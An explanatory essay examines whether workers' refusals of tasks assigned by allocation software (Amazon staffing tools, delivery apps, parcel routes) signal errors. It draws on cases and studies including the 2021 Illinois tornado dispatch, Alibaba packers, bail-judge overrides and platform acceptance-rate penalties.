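# Worker refusals as error signals for AI systems that assign physical work

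## What counts as a refusal when software assigns the work

An allocation system is software that decides which worker does which physical task, when, where or by what route. Warehouses use such systems to move people between stations, delivery apps to match couriers with orders, and parcel companies to plan a driver's stops for the day. A refusal, as the term is used here, is any act by which a worker does not carry out an assigned or offered task as instructed, whether or not the worker says so. Examples include a courier letting an order lapse and a driver skipping a street that has iced over.

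Many refusals have nothing to do with the quality of the instruction, such as when the pay is poor or the shift is nearly over. But sometimes the worker has noticed something the software has no data on, such as a lift that stopped working ten minutes ago. The refusal may then be the only warning the operator gets before someone is hurt. How often this happens depends a good deal on what data the software has.

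### How the work gets assigned

Large sorting warehouses move staff between stations during a shift because packages pile up at some stations and run short at others. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Amazon is testing a tool for this called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. The newsletter item is based on internal documents that projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours a year. Amazon disputes that figure and says that managers stay in charge and the tool only gets information to them faster.

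In *Learning to Staff*, Amazon researchers Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, which they tested only in simulation. They trained it on just under 42,000 hours of records from several sites. The records show, every five minutes, each worker's anonymous ID and role, the output rate of each stage of the line, and how full the buffers (the queues between stages) are. From these data the system proposes who should move where to get the highest throughput, meaning units processed per hour, over the whole shift.

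For every occupied position, a neural network computes a probability for each possible destination, including staying put. The worker moves only if the probability of staying falls below 0.1. The researchers chose this threshold because each move reduces output while the person walks over and settles in. The calculation includes no other drawback of moving.

The training method matters for refusals because it can teach the software to avoid choices that managers made to protect workers. The software learns from managers' past decisions, each scored as A = G − V(s), where G is the throughput that followed the decision and V(s) is the throughput the software would have expected from the situation s. Training then makes the decision more or less likely in proportion to A + α, where α is a constant that keeps the software close to what managers used to do. Suppose a manager kept a worker with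 a bad back off a heavy station and output dropped, making A negative. If A is below −α, training makes the software less likely to repeat that choice, and nothing in the records shows why the manager made it.

Kujanpää and colleagues acknowledge that managers have knowledge the data do not capture, and they designed the system so that a manager can change or override its suggestions. An override here is any case where a worker or supervisor replaces the system's instruction with their own choice. In simulation, the best version of the system beat replayed human decisions by 2.4%, although replayed decisions cannot adapt when the simulated warehouse drifts away from the real one.

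So a broken lift would show up in these data late and indirectly, as a queue growing at one stage. A worker's back injury would show up, if at all, as a slightly lower output rate for the whole stage. The screens people watch may not show much more detail. Bloomberg Businessweek found a control desk at a fulfilment centre outside Seattle with nine screens, on which thousands of blue dots stood for robots and small yellow figures for the humans loading and unloading them.

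Designers can include some of the physical strain in the calculation. *Robotic warehousing operations* (2024), which came out of a collaboration with Amazon, describes a model that assigns customer orders to workstations to raise throughput while limiting congestion and the workload of human pickers. This helps a picker who would otherwise get too many orders, but not one whose shoulder gave out that morning, unless someone enters that information. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026) reports a similar complaint from managers in Amazon's staffing pilot, who said the software didn't account for individual strengths and weaknesses. Amazon says only a few managers were involved.

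A delivery app, by contrast, offers the courier a job. The offer appears on the courier's phone for a short time, and the courier takes it or does not. To make the match, the software needs at least the courier's position, the pick-up point, the destination and an estimate of the travel time. It probably optimises for fast delivery at low cost, but this is hard to tell from outside. *Occupational safety and health risks of parcel delivery work*, a case study from EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes the algorithms as often not transparent.

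The same case study lists hazards that can hurt a courier, such as weather, traffic, the lack of a safe place to stop, heavy or awkward loads, and contact with clients. A parcel can also break open and release something harmful that the courier did not know was inside. An employer would normally assess these risks, for instance by listing dangerous junctions and past accidents along the likely routes. EU-OSHA finds that platforms typically skip this because they do not take on the role of employer. The matching software therefore lacks even the hazard data that someone could have collected in advance. If a customer threatened a courier last week and nobody recorded it, the software treats that address like any other.

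Couriers who deliver parcels through platforms also usually don't know what kind of task to expect, how long it will take or where it will be. They probably discover many hazards only after accepting a job, when they reach an icy hill or the recipient's door. If so, a cancellation halfway through a job deserves a closer look than a declined offer, other things being equal.

The parcel route is the oldest of the three arrangements and, in its simplest form, the most rigid. Before the shift, software uses the addresses, the number of parcels, any promised delivery times and the usual driving times to order the stops so that everything is delivered in as few hours as possible. The driver then sets off with the whole day's work in the van. A warehouse system gets new figures within minutes, but a route planned at dawn can't account for ice that forms at noon. A driver who runs into trouble has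 to call or text a dispatcher, who may not have the authority to change anything.

Language models have lately begun to direct people as well. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants restock the shelves and greet customers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Andon Labs, the company running the experiment, formally employs the attendants (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, 2026). Agents can also hire people for odd jobs through the website RentAHuman. It had more than 11,000 job ads when Semafor wrote about it, and one agent helping to run a convention had paid a person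 to bring more beer.

Unlike a staffing optimiser, an agent of this kind can process an objection written in ordinary sentences, but it may no longer have access to that objection a week later. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of a policy it had written itself.

### The forms a refusal takes

The plainest way to refuse a task is to decline the offer, and letting the offer time out has the same effect. After accepting, a worker can cancel, change the method or route, or start the task and stop midway. A supervisor can also override the instruction on the worker's behalf. The table shows which of these are possible in practice in each setting, even if workers are penalized for them. Some platforms, for example, rank couriers by acceptance rate, the share of offered tasks they accept.

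| Form of refusal | Warehouse staffing | Delivery app | Fixed parcel route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declining an offer | No offer to decline; the worker has to tell a supervisor | Yes, in the app | Only by turning down the whole route before the shift |
| Letting it time out | No countdown; the nearest thing is staying put until the next recalculation | Yes | No |
| Cancelling after acceptance | No separate step | Usually | Only by handing parcels back before leaving |
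| Changing the method or route | Yes, mostly without a trace in the data | Yes; the phone's location may show a detour | Yes, by skipping or reordering stops |
| Stopping midway | Yes, by leaving the station | Yes, by abandoning the order or logging off | Yes, by pulling over or driving back with the parcels |
| Supervisor's override | Yes, and often the main channel | Rarely; there may be only a support desk | Yes, through the dispatcher |

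Many refusals are silent refusals, meaning the worker never states them. The system records the same expired offer whether a courier recognised a dangerous address or had their phone in a pocket. Refusals are even harder to detect when the worker changes the method. A picker who thinks a load is too heavy and splits it into two trips has rejected the instruction as given, but the system records a completed task, perhaps a slow one.

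Overrides can hide who objected. In the design that Kujanpää and colleagues propose, the software would log the manager's decisions and could keep learning from them. Suppose the software plans to move a worker, she says her back hurts, and the manager leaves her where she is. The log would record the manager's edit to the staffing plan but not the worker's complaint, so an engineer reading it later could easily mistake the edit for a disagreement about throughput.

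### What a refusal is evidence of

An error signal is an observation that raises the probability that the system's instruction was wrong. A refusal is therefore an error signal if P(wrong | refused) is greater than P(wrong). Refusals can meet this requirement even if most of them are unjustified, because wrong instructions only need to be more common among refused instructions than among instructions in general.

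In a hypothetical week, a warehouse issues 1,000 instructions, 20 of them wrong. Workers refuse 50 instructions, including 10 of the wrong ones. Precision is the share of flagged refusals that point to a real hazard or error. If the warehouse flags every refusal for review, precision is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Recall is the share of real hazards or errors that refusals flag, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. A refused instruction is ten times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random (20% versus 2%), but four in five refused instructions are not wrong.

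Precision can rise while recall falls. Suppose the workers grow cautious about refusing, and the next week they refuse only 10 instructions, 5 of them wrong, while the number of wrong instructions stays at 20. Precision rises to 50%, but recall drops to 25%, and 15 wrong instructions now go unchallenged, up from 10. A manager looking only at the refusal log would think the workers had become more sensible. The log doesn't include those 15 instructions, so finding them takes another record, such as injury reports.

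An assignment can be wrong without being dangerous. Kujanpää and colleagues also tried language models as staffing advisers, and in an early experiment they trained one only on cases where the chosen action had improved throughput. It recommended too many moves and did not learn that it is often best to leave people where they are. A worker who ignored one of those recommendations and stayed put could well have been right by the software's own measure, even if the move was safe.

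### The driver in the tornado

On the evening of 10 December 2021, a tornado struck an Amazon warehouse in Edwardsville, Illinois, and killed six workers. Bloomberg News' *Amazon driver texts reveal chaos as Illinois tornado bore down* (2021) published messages from that evening between a dispatcher and a delivery driver who was about 30 miles away. The driver worked for one of the separate companies that deliver for Amazon, as Amazon pointed out in Fox Business' *Amazon dispatcher forced driver to continue delivery during tornadoes or face termination*.

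At 7:08 pm the driver wrote that her radio had been going off. The dispatcher told her to keep driving, because they could not call people back for a warning unless Amazon told them to. At 7:40 she reported tornado alarms, and the dispatcher again told her to keep delivering. The dispatcher then passed on word from Amazon to shelter in place for 15 to 20 minutes "and then continue as normal" (Audacy, *Amazon driver told to 'just keep delivering' during tornado warnings in Illinois*).

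The driver said she would head back for her own safety because the buildings around her were locked, her van was no shelter, and radar showed the worst of the storm reaching her in 30 minutes. The dispatcher replied that the choice was hers but that "it will be viewed as you refusing your route", and that she would have no job in the morning. Some messages later, the dispatcher told her to stop and take shelter where she was, and she agreed. Wind had come through the dispatcher's own building and broken a door, so the driver could not have got in anyway.

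According to Bloomberg News, Amazon replied that the dispatcher had not followed standard safety practice and should have directed the driver to seek shelter as soon as she reported sirens. "Under no circumstance should the dispatcher have threatened the driver's employment," the company's spokesperson said. Amazon also said that, during the exchange, its local team had been making sure the delivery companies told their drivers to stop for the evening and take shelter.

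Software may well have planned the route, but a person turned the driver down. She gave the dispatcher her reasons in plain English, and the dispatcher still classed her report as refusing a route. This kind of error predates AI and can happen wherever a plan counts as correct until someone higher up cancels it and a rule penalizes whoever departs from it. An allocation system with a single category for undelivered parcels would make the same error faster. It might not even record the dispute, because the driver never drove back.

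The driver was right that carrying on was dangerous, as Amazon conceded in its statement, but returning to her delivery station may not have been safer. The station was across the highway from the building that the tornado destroyed. If she had set off soon after 7:40, an ordinary 30-mile drive would have brought her there shortly before the tornado touched down near Edwardsville at 8:28 pm. Federal guidance for people caught outdoors is to find a basement or a sturdy building, or to stay in the vehicle if debris is flying, and she had already said that the buildings near her were locked. Her message was good evidence that "keep delivering" was the wrong instruction, but choosing the right one required knowing where the storm was heading and which buildings near her were open.

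## How often workers are right to override an instruction

The delivery driver in Illinois was right that her instruction was dangerous, but driving back may have been no safer. Judging an override means checking both whether the instruction was wrong and whether the worker's alternative was better. If the alternative was better, the instruction could have been improved. But a worker can also recognize a bad instruction and then choose something just as bad.

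Researchers mostly measure whether the worker's alternative was better than the instruction, because they can compare outcomes such as packing time. This can understate how often the instruction was wrong. Suppose workers override 100 instructions. In 20 cases their alternative works better than the instruction would have, in 30 the instruction was wrong but their alternative was no better, and in 50 the instruction was fine. Comparing outcomes would show that the workers were right 20% of the time, although an engineer looking for faults in the software could have found 50 wrong instructions among the overrides.

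### Packers at Alibaba

The most detailed evidence from physical work comes from the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. To minimize wasted space, software there tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box. On average, the departures made packing slower.

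The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the software does not and has a better solution. For instance, an item may be bulkier than its listed dimensions. In a "complexity deviation", the packer dislikes the prescribed arrangement, can't manage it or chooses not to follow it exactly. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* gives the example of orders with many items or unusual shapes. Information deviations make up only part of the 5.8%, so packers improved on the software in fewer than 6 of every 100 packages.

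The second half of the study complicates this unfavorable picture of the packers. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages a packer was likely to move to a larger box. A new version of the software prescribed a larger box for these "targeted" packages from the start. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. The test ran for two weeks in 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Van Mieghem and colleagues' summary.

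Packers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted packages with the old software and 23.8% with the new software. The average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Larger boxes cost more, but Olin Blog puts the potential net gain at more than $2.6 million a year.

So packers lost time when they departed from the instruction, yet packing got faster when the software's instructions moved closer to what they had been doing. This is probably because a packer who tries the small box first, gives up and fetches a bigger one spends time on both attempts. The tight arrangement did well on box volume, which was the software's measure, but worked poorly when someone had to pack it by hand. Even the complexity deviations were therefore an error signal, although a manager could easily take them for sloppiness.

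Packers switched boxes on targeted packages at about five times the overall rate of departures from instructions, so an engineer would have known which packages to examine. The experiment measured time and cost, and a poor choice of box seldom hurts anyone, so the results don't show how often packers are right when they object that a load is too heavy.

### Drivers who leave the shortest route

Delivery drivers also depart in a regular way from the quickest route through all their stops. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) analyses routes that Amazon released for a research competition, 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. Drivers tend to group their stops by zone and work through the zones in an organised order. A model that included rules about zones predicted unseen routes better than one that learned only a penalty for travelling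 between each pair of stops.

The quickest tour in this comparison is the researchers' benchmark, and the drivers may never have received it as an instruction. Predicting what drivers do more accurately also doesn't show that they were right to do it. They may group stops because the parcels are stacked that way in the van, or because they can park once and walk to several doors, and a table of driving times includes neither factor. Drivers are unlikely to be departing from the quickest tour at random, since they do the same thing on thousands of routes. The planner's objective probably leaves out something they care about, although that could be convenience as easily as safety.

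### Bail judges who overruled the software

The strongest evidence that overrides are often mistaken comes from bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decide whether defendants go home before trial. Software scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, then recommends release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

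Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so they compared each judge with the software at the same release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(software at the judge's release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. If ΔM is positive, the judge's overrides made decisions worse. A judge who is stricter than the software but ranks defendants in the same order of risk has a ΔM of zero.

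Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved after release. This is the problem of selective labels, where an outcome is visible only if someone takes the action that leads to it. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so defendants with similar scores are comparable on average whichever judge they face. The researchers compared misconduct among defendants who faced stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how much there would have been if everyone below a given score had been released.

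On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges made override decisions that were no better than random.

A poor choice of alternative can't explain this finding. When the only options are release and detention, a judge who correctly spots a wrong recommendation also picks the right alternative. If a judge's overrides are no better than random, they give an observer practically no reason to doubt the software.

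The good and bad judges had similar years of experience, and they overrode the software about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the software didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone out on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate for unrelated defendants then fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

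An operator therefore can't assume that the people who override most often deserve either less trust or more. Override rates are informative in some settings, though. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires.

Following the software's recommendation is not good evidence that a person agrees with it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation consistent with the results is that judges are blamed less for a bad decision if they followed a recommendation. A warehouse manager could have the same reason to follow a staffing plan they think is bad.

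### Taking the choice away from managers in Peru

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested what happens when managers have no say in who gets which work. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, legal analysts process cases against companies under strict deadlines, and team leaders used to assign the cases. In 2023 the agency built software that assigned them instead, using each case's complexity, deadline and expected days of work, so that analysts would complete as many as possible in the time they had.

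The experiment covered 1,405 cases. The software gave lists of cases to 56 randomly chosen analysts, and managers assigned cases to another 39. By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those on the software's lists. Adjusting for differences between cases and analysts reduces the gap to about 5 percentage points.

That estimate is fairly uncertain. If the software made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of random assignments. Without most of the adjustments, the gap shrinks to 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

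Managers seem to have done better because they knew which analysts could handle which cases. In the managers' group, experienced analysts' cases were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases, compared with only 3 points on the software's lists. The delays also appeared mainly in complex cases, although another test in the paper found no significant difference by complexity.

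The comparison was somewhat unfair to the software. The agency ran the software in June 2023, before hiring 34 of the analysts, so it had no information about them. Managers had fewer analysts than usual to assign, so they may have chosen more carefully. Ferreira and Cermeño León also caution that results might differ if managers could override the software's recommendations.

They did test one milder use of the same software, in which the agency displayed completion dates suggested by the software on a random selection of cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. The software was more useful when it helped people plan and left them their discretion than when it replaced that discretion.

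### How much of this applies to physical work

The managers in Peru knew their staff from daily work, whereas a bail judge has to predict what a stranger will do over the coming months. Many worker refusals require little prediction. A picker who says her shoulder hurts can feel the pain, and a courier who reports a locked gate can see it. Workers are probably right about such things far more often than judges are about defendants.

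Workers may be no better than judges at estimating rare dangers. Most icy steps don't make anyone fall, so a courier who refuses to climb them seldom finds out whether refusing was necessary. A recent accident could also influence workers too much, as the violent cases did with the worse judges. But a colleague's fall is a good reason to avoid the same steps, whereas a stranger's arrest has little bearing on the next defendant.

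Mistaken overrides also differ in their consequences. Suppose a warehouse loses 10 minutes whenever someone refuses a lift and another worker has to fetch a trolley, while a back injury takes away 200 hours of work. Refusing saves time on average if the chance of injury is above 10 minutes divided by 200 hours, or 1 in 1,200. Workers could then be wrong about a thousand times for every injury they prevent, and the warehouse would still save time, in addition to sparing someone the pain. When a packer wrongly takes a larger box, there are no prevented injuries to make up for the lost time.

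The bail method also depends on the judges having a single objective. The law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could score every decision on the same scale. Workers, however, weigh safety against pay, tiredness and the wish to finish on time. When an override looks like a mistake in the throughput figures, the worker may have judged the load correctly or may have wanted an easier job. An operator who wants to score overrides first has to decide which outcome to score them on.

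The office studies are probably most useful as a warning about averages. Even when most overrides fail, a minority of people may reliably know better, and the software's own data may not show who they are.

### The dispute over Amazon's staffing software

In July 2026 Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that Amazon warehouse managers were overriding staffing software the company is piloting. The pilot includes Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends staff moves during a shift, and DOPLERS, which calculates how many people each area needs. Managers ignored the recommendations and asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, describes a manager who asked for this soon after the first test of enforcement and a product manager who agreed within minutes to suspend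 enforcement.

The managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume, pulled people away from urgent areas and caused packages to circle the building instead of going through the first time. Some also reported that they could not reassign idle staff, or that workers could not take on new tasks while the systems synchronised.

Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a manager who asked whether the software understood that a very tall, 250-pound man was much better at one job than a 67-year-old woman under five feet tall. That could be the kind of knowledge that helped the managers in Peru, or the kind of stereotype that misled the worse bail judges. Comparing how the two workers do at the job would show which it is.

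Some of the overrides were not based on knowledge of the floor. According to IT之家, Amazon's documents also describe sites that kept more staff than they needed, edited time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes. Managers wanted to keep people in their own areas to protect output there. A manager who refuses to give up a worker may be right that the area needs that person, even when moving them would be better for the warehouse as a whole.

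Amazon's planners saw the overrides as the obstacle. One planning document, quoted by Shopifreaks, reads "Enforcement is our highest-leverage mechanism and we're doubling down" and lists "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026. The planners also counted a fall in manual staffing changes as success. That is a poor measure if some of the changes were correct, because the number would fall whether the software made fewer mistakes or managers stopped fixing them.

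Amazon disputes this account. It told Business Insider that the premise was wrong, that it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It said the quoted material came from an early planning document and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It also said it would use test results and employee feedback to refine the system before any wider rollout. The reports don't show how many overrides improved matters, so it remains unclear who was right about the software.

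### Whether measuring accuracy requires enforcement

IT之家 reports that, according to one of the internal documents, Amazon could not properly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This argument has some merit, because when a manager rejects a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened if the manager had followed it. The bail researchers faced the same selective labels problem.

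Evaluating only the recommendations that managers follow can make software look better than it is. Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them bad, and managers override 60 of the bad ones and 40 good ones. Of the 900 they follow, 40 are bad, so an engineer who evaluates only those would estimate an error rate of 4.4% instead of 10%. The underestimate grows as managers get better at catching errors.

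If Amazon enforced all 1,000 recommendations, it would learn how many packages moved under the software's plan, but it would have no current results from the managers' own decisions to compare that with. The company needs to observe both to find out whether the software does better than the managers.

An experiment can provide that comparison without requiring workers to obey the software all the time. Amazon could follow the software on randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on the others, much as the agency in Peru did with its analysts. It could also randomise the instructions and leave workers free to depart from them, as Alibaba did. This second design measures how well the instructions work in practice, including the effect of overrides. That measure is usually more useful to a company deciding which version to install.

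Angelova and colleagues did not run an experiment, but their study shows how much depends on having some source of random variation. When they filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values, the share of judges who did worse than the software could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Using the near-random assignment of cases narrowed the estimate to about 90%. A warehouse could try the same approach if managers who override at different rates rotate between comparable shifts. It would not work if the most experienced manager always got the busiest night, or if the company could not say which outcome it was trying to improve.

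When an instruction may be dangerous, enforcing it is a particularly bad way to test whether a worker was right to refuse, because the worker could be injured. It is also often unnecessary, because someone can check the worker's claim directly, for example by inspecting a lift that the worker says is broken. Any experiment with enforcement should therefore let workers refuse on safety grounds and include only decisions where the worst outcome is a slow shift.

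### What inspectors decide about dangerous work

In some countries, officials rule on refusals. Canadian workers have a legal right to refuse dangerous work, and a government inspector can be called in if the dispute continues. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca, a site with transcripts from Canada's parliament, said that more than 80% of federal decisions found "no danger", which at first sight suggests that workers are usually wrong.

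The witness added that those refusals "weren't deemed illegitimate". According to PSAC, a Canadian public-service union, a federal decision can be "danger", "no danger" or "no right to refuse". Under the last, a worker can lose the case even if the task is dangerous, because the hazard is a normal condition of the job or because refusing would put someone else's life in danger.

Refusals succeeded even less often in Ontario, which has its own law, during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met, the issue will be treated* cites ministry figures of 172 refusal notices in March 2020, 65 in April and 29 in May. Of almost 300 notices during the pandemic, the ministry had upheld one related to Covid-19.

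The reason lies largely in the definition. In *Ontario's Ministry of Labour Says Workers Can't Refuse Work Until COVID-19 Appears* (2020), a ministry spokesperson told PressProgress that the hazard had to be present at the moment of refusal. If there was no Covid-19 in the workplace, the ministry handled the case as a complaint. It also issued no orders against businesses merely for ignoring public health guidelines. So a worker who refused because the employer had made no room for distancing could be right about the risk and still not have the refusal upheld. Stephanie Premji, a labour studies professor at McMaster University, called this reading of the law too strict.

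Inspectors also see only a selected group of refusals. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* explains that the employer investigates first, and the worker returns if that resolves the problem. An inspector gets involved only if the worker still has reasonable grounds to refuse. If a supervisor replaces a missing machine guard within ten minutes, for example, no inspector sees the case. The clearest hazards probably get fixed before an inspector is called, so doubtful cases make up more of what inspectors see.

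"Upheld" means that the worker kept refusing after the employer's investigation and an inspector then found that the refusal met the legal test. The share of refusals upheld is therefore a poor estimate of precision. Software trained on these rulings to recognise justified refusals would learn to dismiss nearly all of them, including those that employers had accepted without an inspector's ruling.

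The number of refusals may be more informative than the rulings. The Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Report Card* (2006) lists 321 refusals in 2004/05, or about 27 a month. The 172 notices in March 2020 are more than six times that monthly average. The years are far apart, and the ministry may have changed how it counts. Still, such a large increase at the start of a pandemic suggests that workers were responding to a real hazard, even though inspectors upheld almost none of their refusals.

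The same statistics suggest that formal refusals miss most dangers. In 2004/05, Ontario's inspectors issued 3,849 stop-work orders in construction, which they use when a hazard is imminent. Construction workers made 6 recorded refusals that year, so there were more than 600 orders for every refusal. The count leaves out refusals that never reached the ministry, and builders may well have turned down many unsafe jobs without calling it a refusal. But anyone relying on the official record of refusals would have learned very little about where construction work was dangerous.

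## How penalties and surveillance hide refusals

Ontario's construction workers probably made so few recorded refusals partly because they stood to lose something by refusing. An allocation system can increase what workers lose by refusing, even if nobody means to punish safety complaints. For example, a rule meant to stop couriers from turning down badly paid orders also penalizes a courier who refuses an order because of an icy hill.

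### What a refusal costs

When couriers and drivers on piece rates refuse a job, the first penalty is unpaid waiting time. App drivers in California have a guaranteed minimum income, but according to Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021), it covers only the time from accepting a trip to completing it. A driver who refuses a trip and waits 15 minutes for another therefore earns nothing for the wait.

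Bonuses add to what workers lose by refusing. In *The “AI Mode”*, Lee (2024) studied delivery riders in the Netherlands and South Korea through interviews, online chat groups and a month of riding for a Dutch platform. Platforms there often pay extra for completing a set number of deliveries within a set time. A rider who needs 20 deliveries for the bonus and has done 19 can lose all of it by refusing the last one. Platforms also pay extra in bad weather, so riders lose the most money by refusing when road conditions are worst.

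Repeated rejection of orders, which lengthens delivery times, also triggers bonuses. Raising the pay makes sense if six riders refuse an order because it pays too little. But if they refuse it because the stairs are unlit and icy, the bonus may only attract the rider who most needs the money.

Ride-hailing companies have used harsher methods. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* lists three: hiding most trip details from drivers, locking drivers out for up to 15 minutes, and deactivating the accounts of those who reject too many trips. Deactivation suspends or closes the account, so the worker loses all income from it.

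In a warehouse, a refusal may show up as idle time. A picker who stops at a leaning pallet and goes to find a supervisor scans nothing while she is away. If managers discipline people for gaps between scans, she may lift from the pallet anyway to protect her job. Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project on working conditions, found that surveillance and algorithmic management leave workers in Amazon's UK warehouses "very little latitude for decision-making". This doesn't show how often managers punish idle time, but workers with so little latitude have few ways to stop unnoticed.

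Lee found that South Korean delivery apps now open in an "AI mode" that assigns orders automatically. Riders can accept or decline orders only if they switch to a general mode. In AI mode every order looks accepted, so a 100% acceptance rate doesn't show what riders thought of the orders.

Riders for the Dutch platform Thuisbezorgd can't decline orders either, but they object less because they earn an hourly wage. Hourly pay means a rider loses less money by refusing, but it doesn't help the operator learn about a flooded street if the app gives the rider no way to report one.

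### The current rules at Deliveroo, DoorDash and Uber

Platforms now tend to treat a declined offer more leniently than an abandoned job. Deliveroo's *What do I need to know about rejecting orders?* tells UK riders that there is no penalty for rejecting an order. The Irish version specifies that this applies "before you accept it". The table compares Deliveroo's rules with those in DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained* and Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates*.

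| Platform | Declining an offer | Dropping an accepted job | Excuses the platform names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveroo | No penalty | Doing so regularly can end future offers | Breakdown, closed restaurant, long wait |
| DoorDash | No minimum acceptance rate, but a low one can cost the courier rewards | Risk of deactivation below a 90% completion rate | Causes outside the courier's control, such as an emergency |
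| Uber | Can cost the driver a reward tier, depending on the city | Can cost the driver a reward tier | Safety reasons, or a customer who isn't at the pick-up point |

DoorDash couriers earn points for six measures, including acceptance rate, and those in the top rewards tier get priority on all offers and can expect the shortest waits, according to DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*. In New York City, couriers must meet a minimum acceptance rate to qualify for any rewards, according to DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program*. The rate covers the last 100 offers, so a refusal stays on the record until 100 more offers have arrived. An offer that times out also counts as a decline.

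Uber Pro, Uber's rewards scheme for drivers, pays those in the higher tiers 5% more on eligible trips and sends them more requests of their own. The rules vary by place. In Hong Kong, Uber may immediately stop showing drivers the direction and duration of trips if their acceptance rate falls below 85%. Uber's listed quality criteria for UK drivers include customer rating and cancellation rate, but not acceptance rate.

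Cancelling a trip can bring a heavier penalty than declining one. An Uber driver with a cancellation rate above 4% can't move up a tier, and one with a rate above 10% immediately loses the rewards of the higher tiers. The rate covers the last 100 accepted trips, so a driver loses the rewards at the eleventh cancellation. The driver gets them back only when the rate is 4% or lower, so at least seven of those cancellations have to drop out of the count.

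In principle, drivers who cancel for safety should escape this. Uber says in a footnote that trips cancelled for safety reasons don't count towards the "cancellation fee calculation", by which it probably means the cancellation rate. It doesn't mention a similar exemption for declined requests. A driver who sees that a trip leads into a flooded area could therefore be better off accepting it and then cancelling for safety than declining at once, although declining would let Uber find another driver sooner or notice the problem.

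At the other two platforms, workers can't always tell what will be excused. Deliveroo's list of excuses gives only examples, so a rider who turns back at an icy hill may well be excused but can't be sure. DoorDash excuses couriers who attempted a delivery and failed for reasons outside their control, but a courier who turns back at a dark underpass could reasonably wonder whether that counts as an attempt.

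DoorDash's platform access policy lets couriers occasionally cancel a delivery they have accepted, but only before they pick up the items. Couriers often discover a hazard only at the customer's door, after picking up the food, so a refusal based on first-hand knowledge of the hazard puts their account at risk unless DoorDash accepts the excuse. In areas with DoorDash's older rewards scheme, dropping one order mid-shift can also push a courier below a tier's minimum and remove its benefits, according to DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program*.

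Records of cancellations can also be wrong. Ron Walter, a courier who runs the website EntreCourier, describes bicycle deliveries for Uber Eats that turned out to be 8 miles long. Walter called support to say the trips were too long and left the food at the restaurant. Uber still sent Walter warnings for supposedly picking up the orders and never delivering them.

### Uber's changes in California

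Uber changed how much information and freedom it gave drivers in California, then partly reversed the change. Uber's *Keeping you in the driver's seat* announced that all drivers in the state would see the distance, destination and fare of every trip before accepting it. Drivers got the feature in January 2020. Before that, they had to accept trips without most of this information.

After the change, a third of California drivers declined more than 80% of their requests, Uber told the San Francisco Chronicle, according to FOX Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Verdict reports that about a fifth of would-be passengers couldn't find a ride, seven times as many as before. Ride completion at the San Francisco and Los Angeles airports fell by 60%.

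In May 2021 Uber limited trip details to drivers who had accepted at least 5 of their last 10 requests, counting cancellations as declines. Drivers who fell below that had to accept their next few requests without seeing the details to get them back. A driver who had just turned down several trips for good reasons then had less information for judging the next ones. The app also warned drivers when they were one request away from losing the details, which gave them a strong reason to accept the next one.

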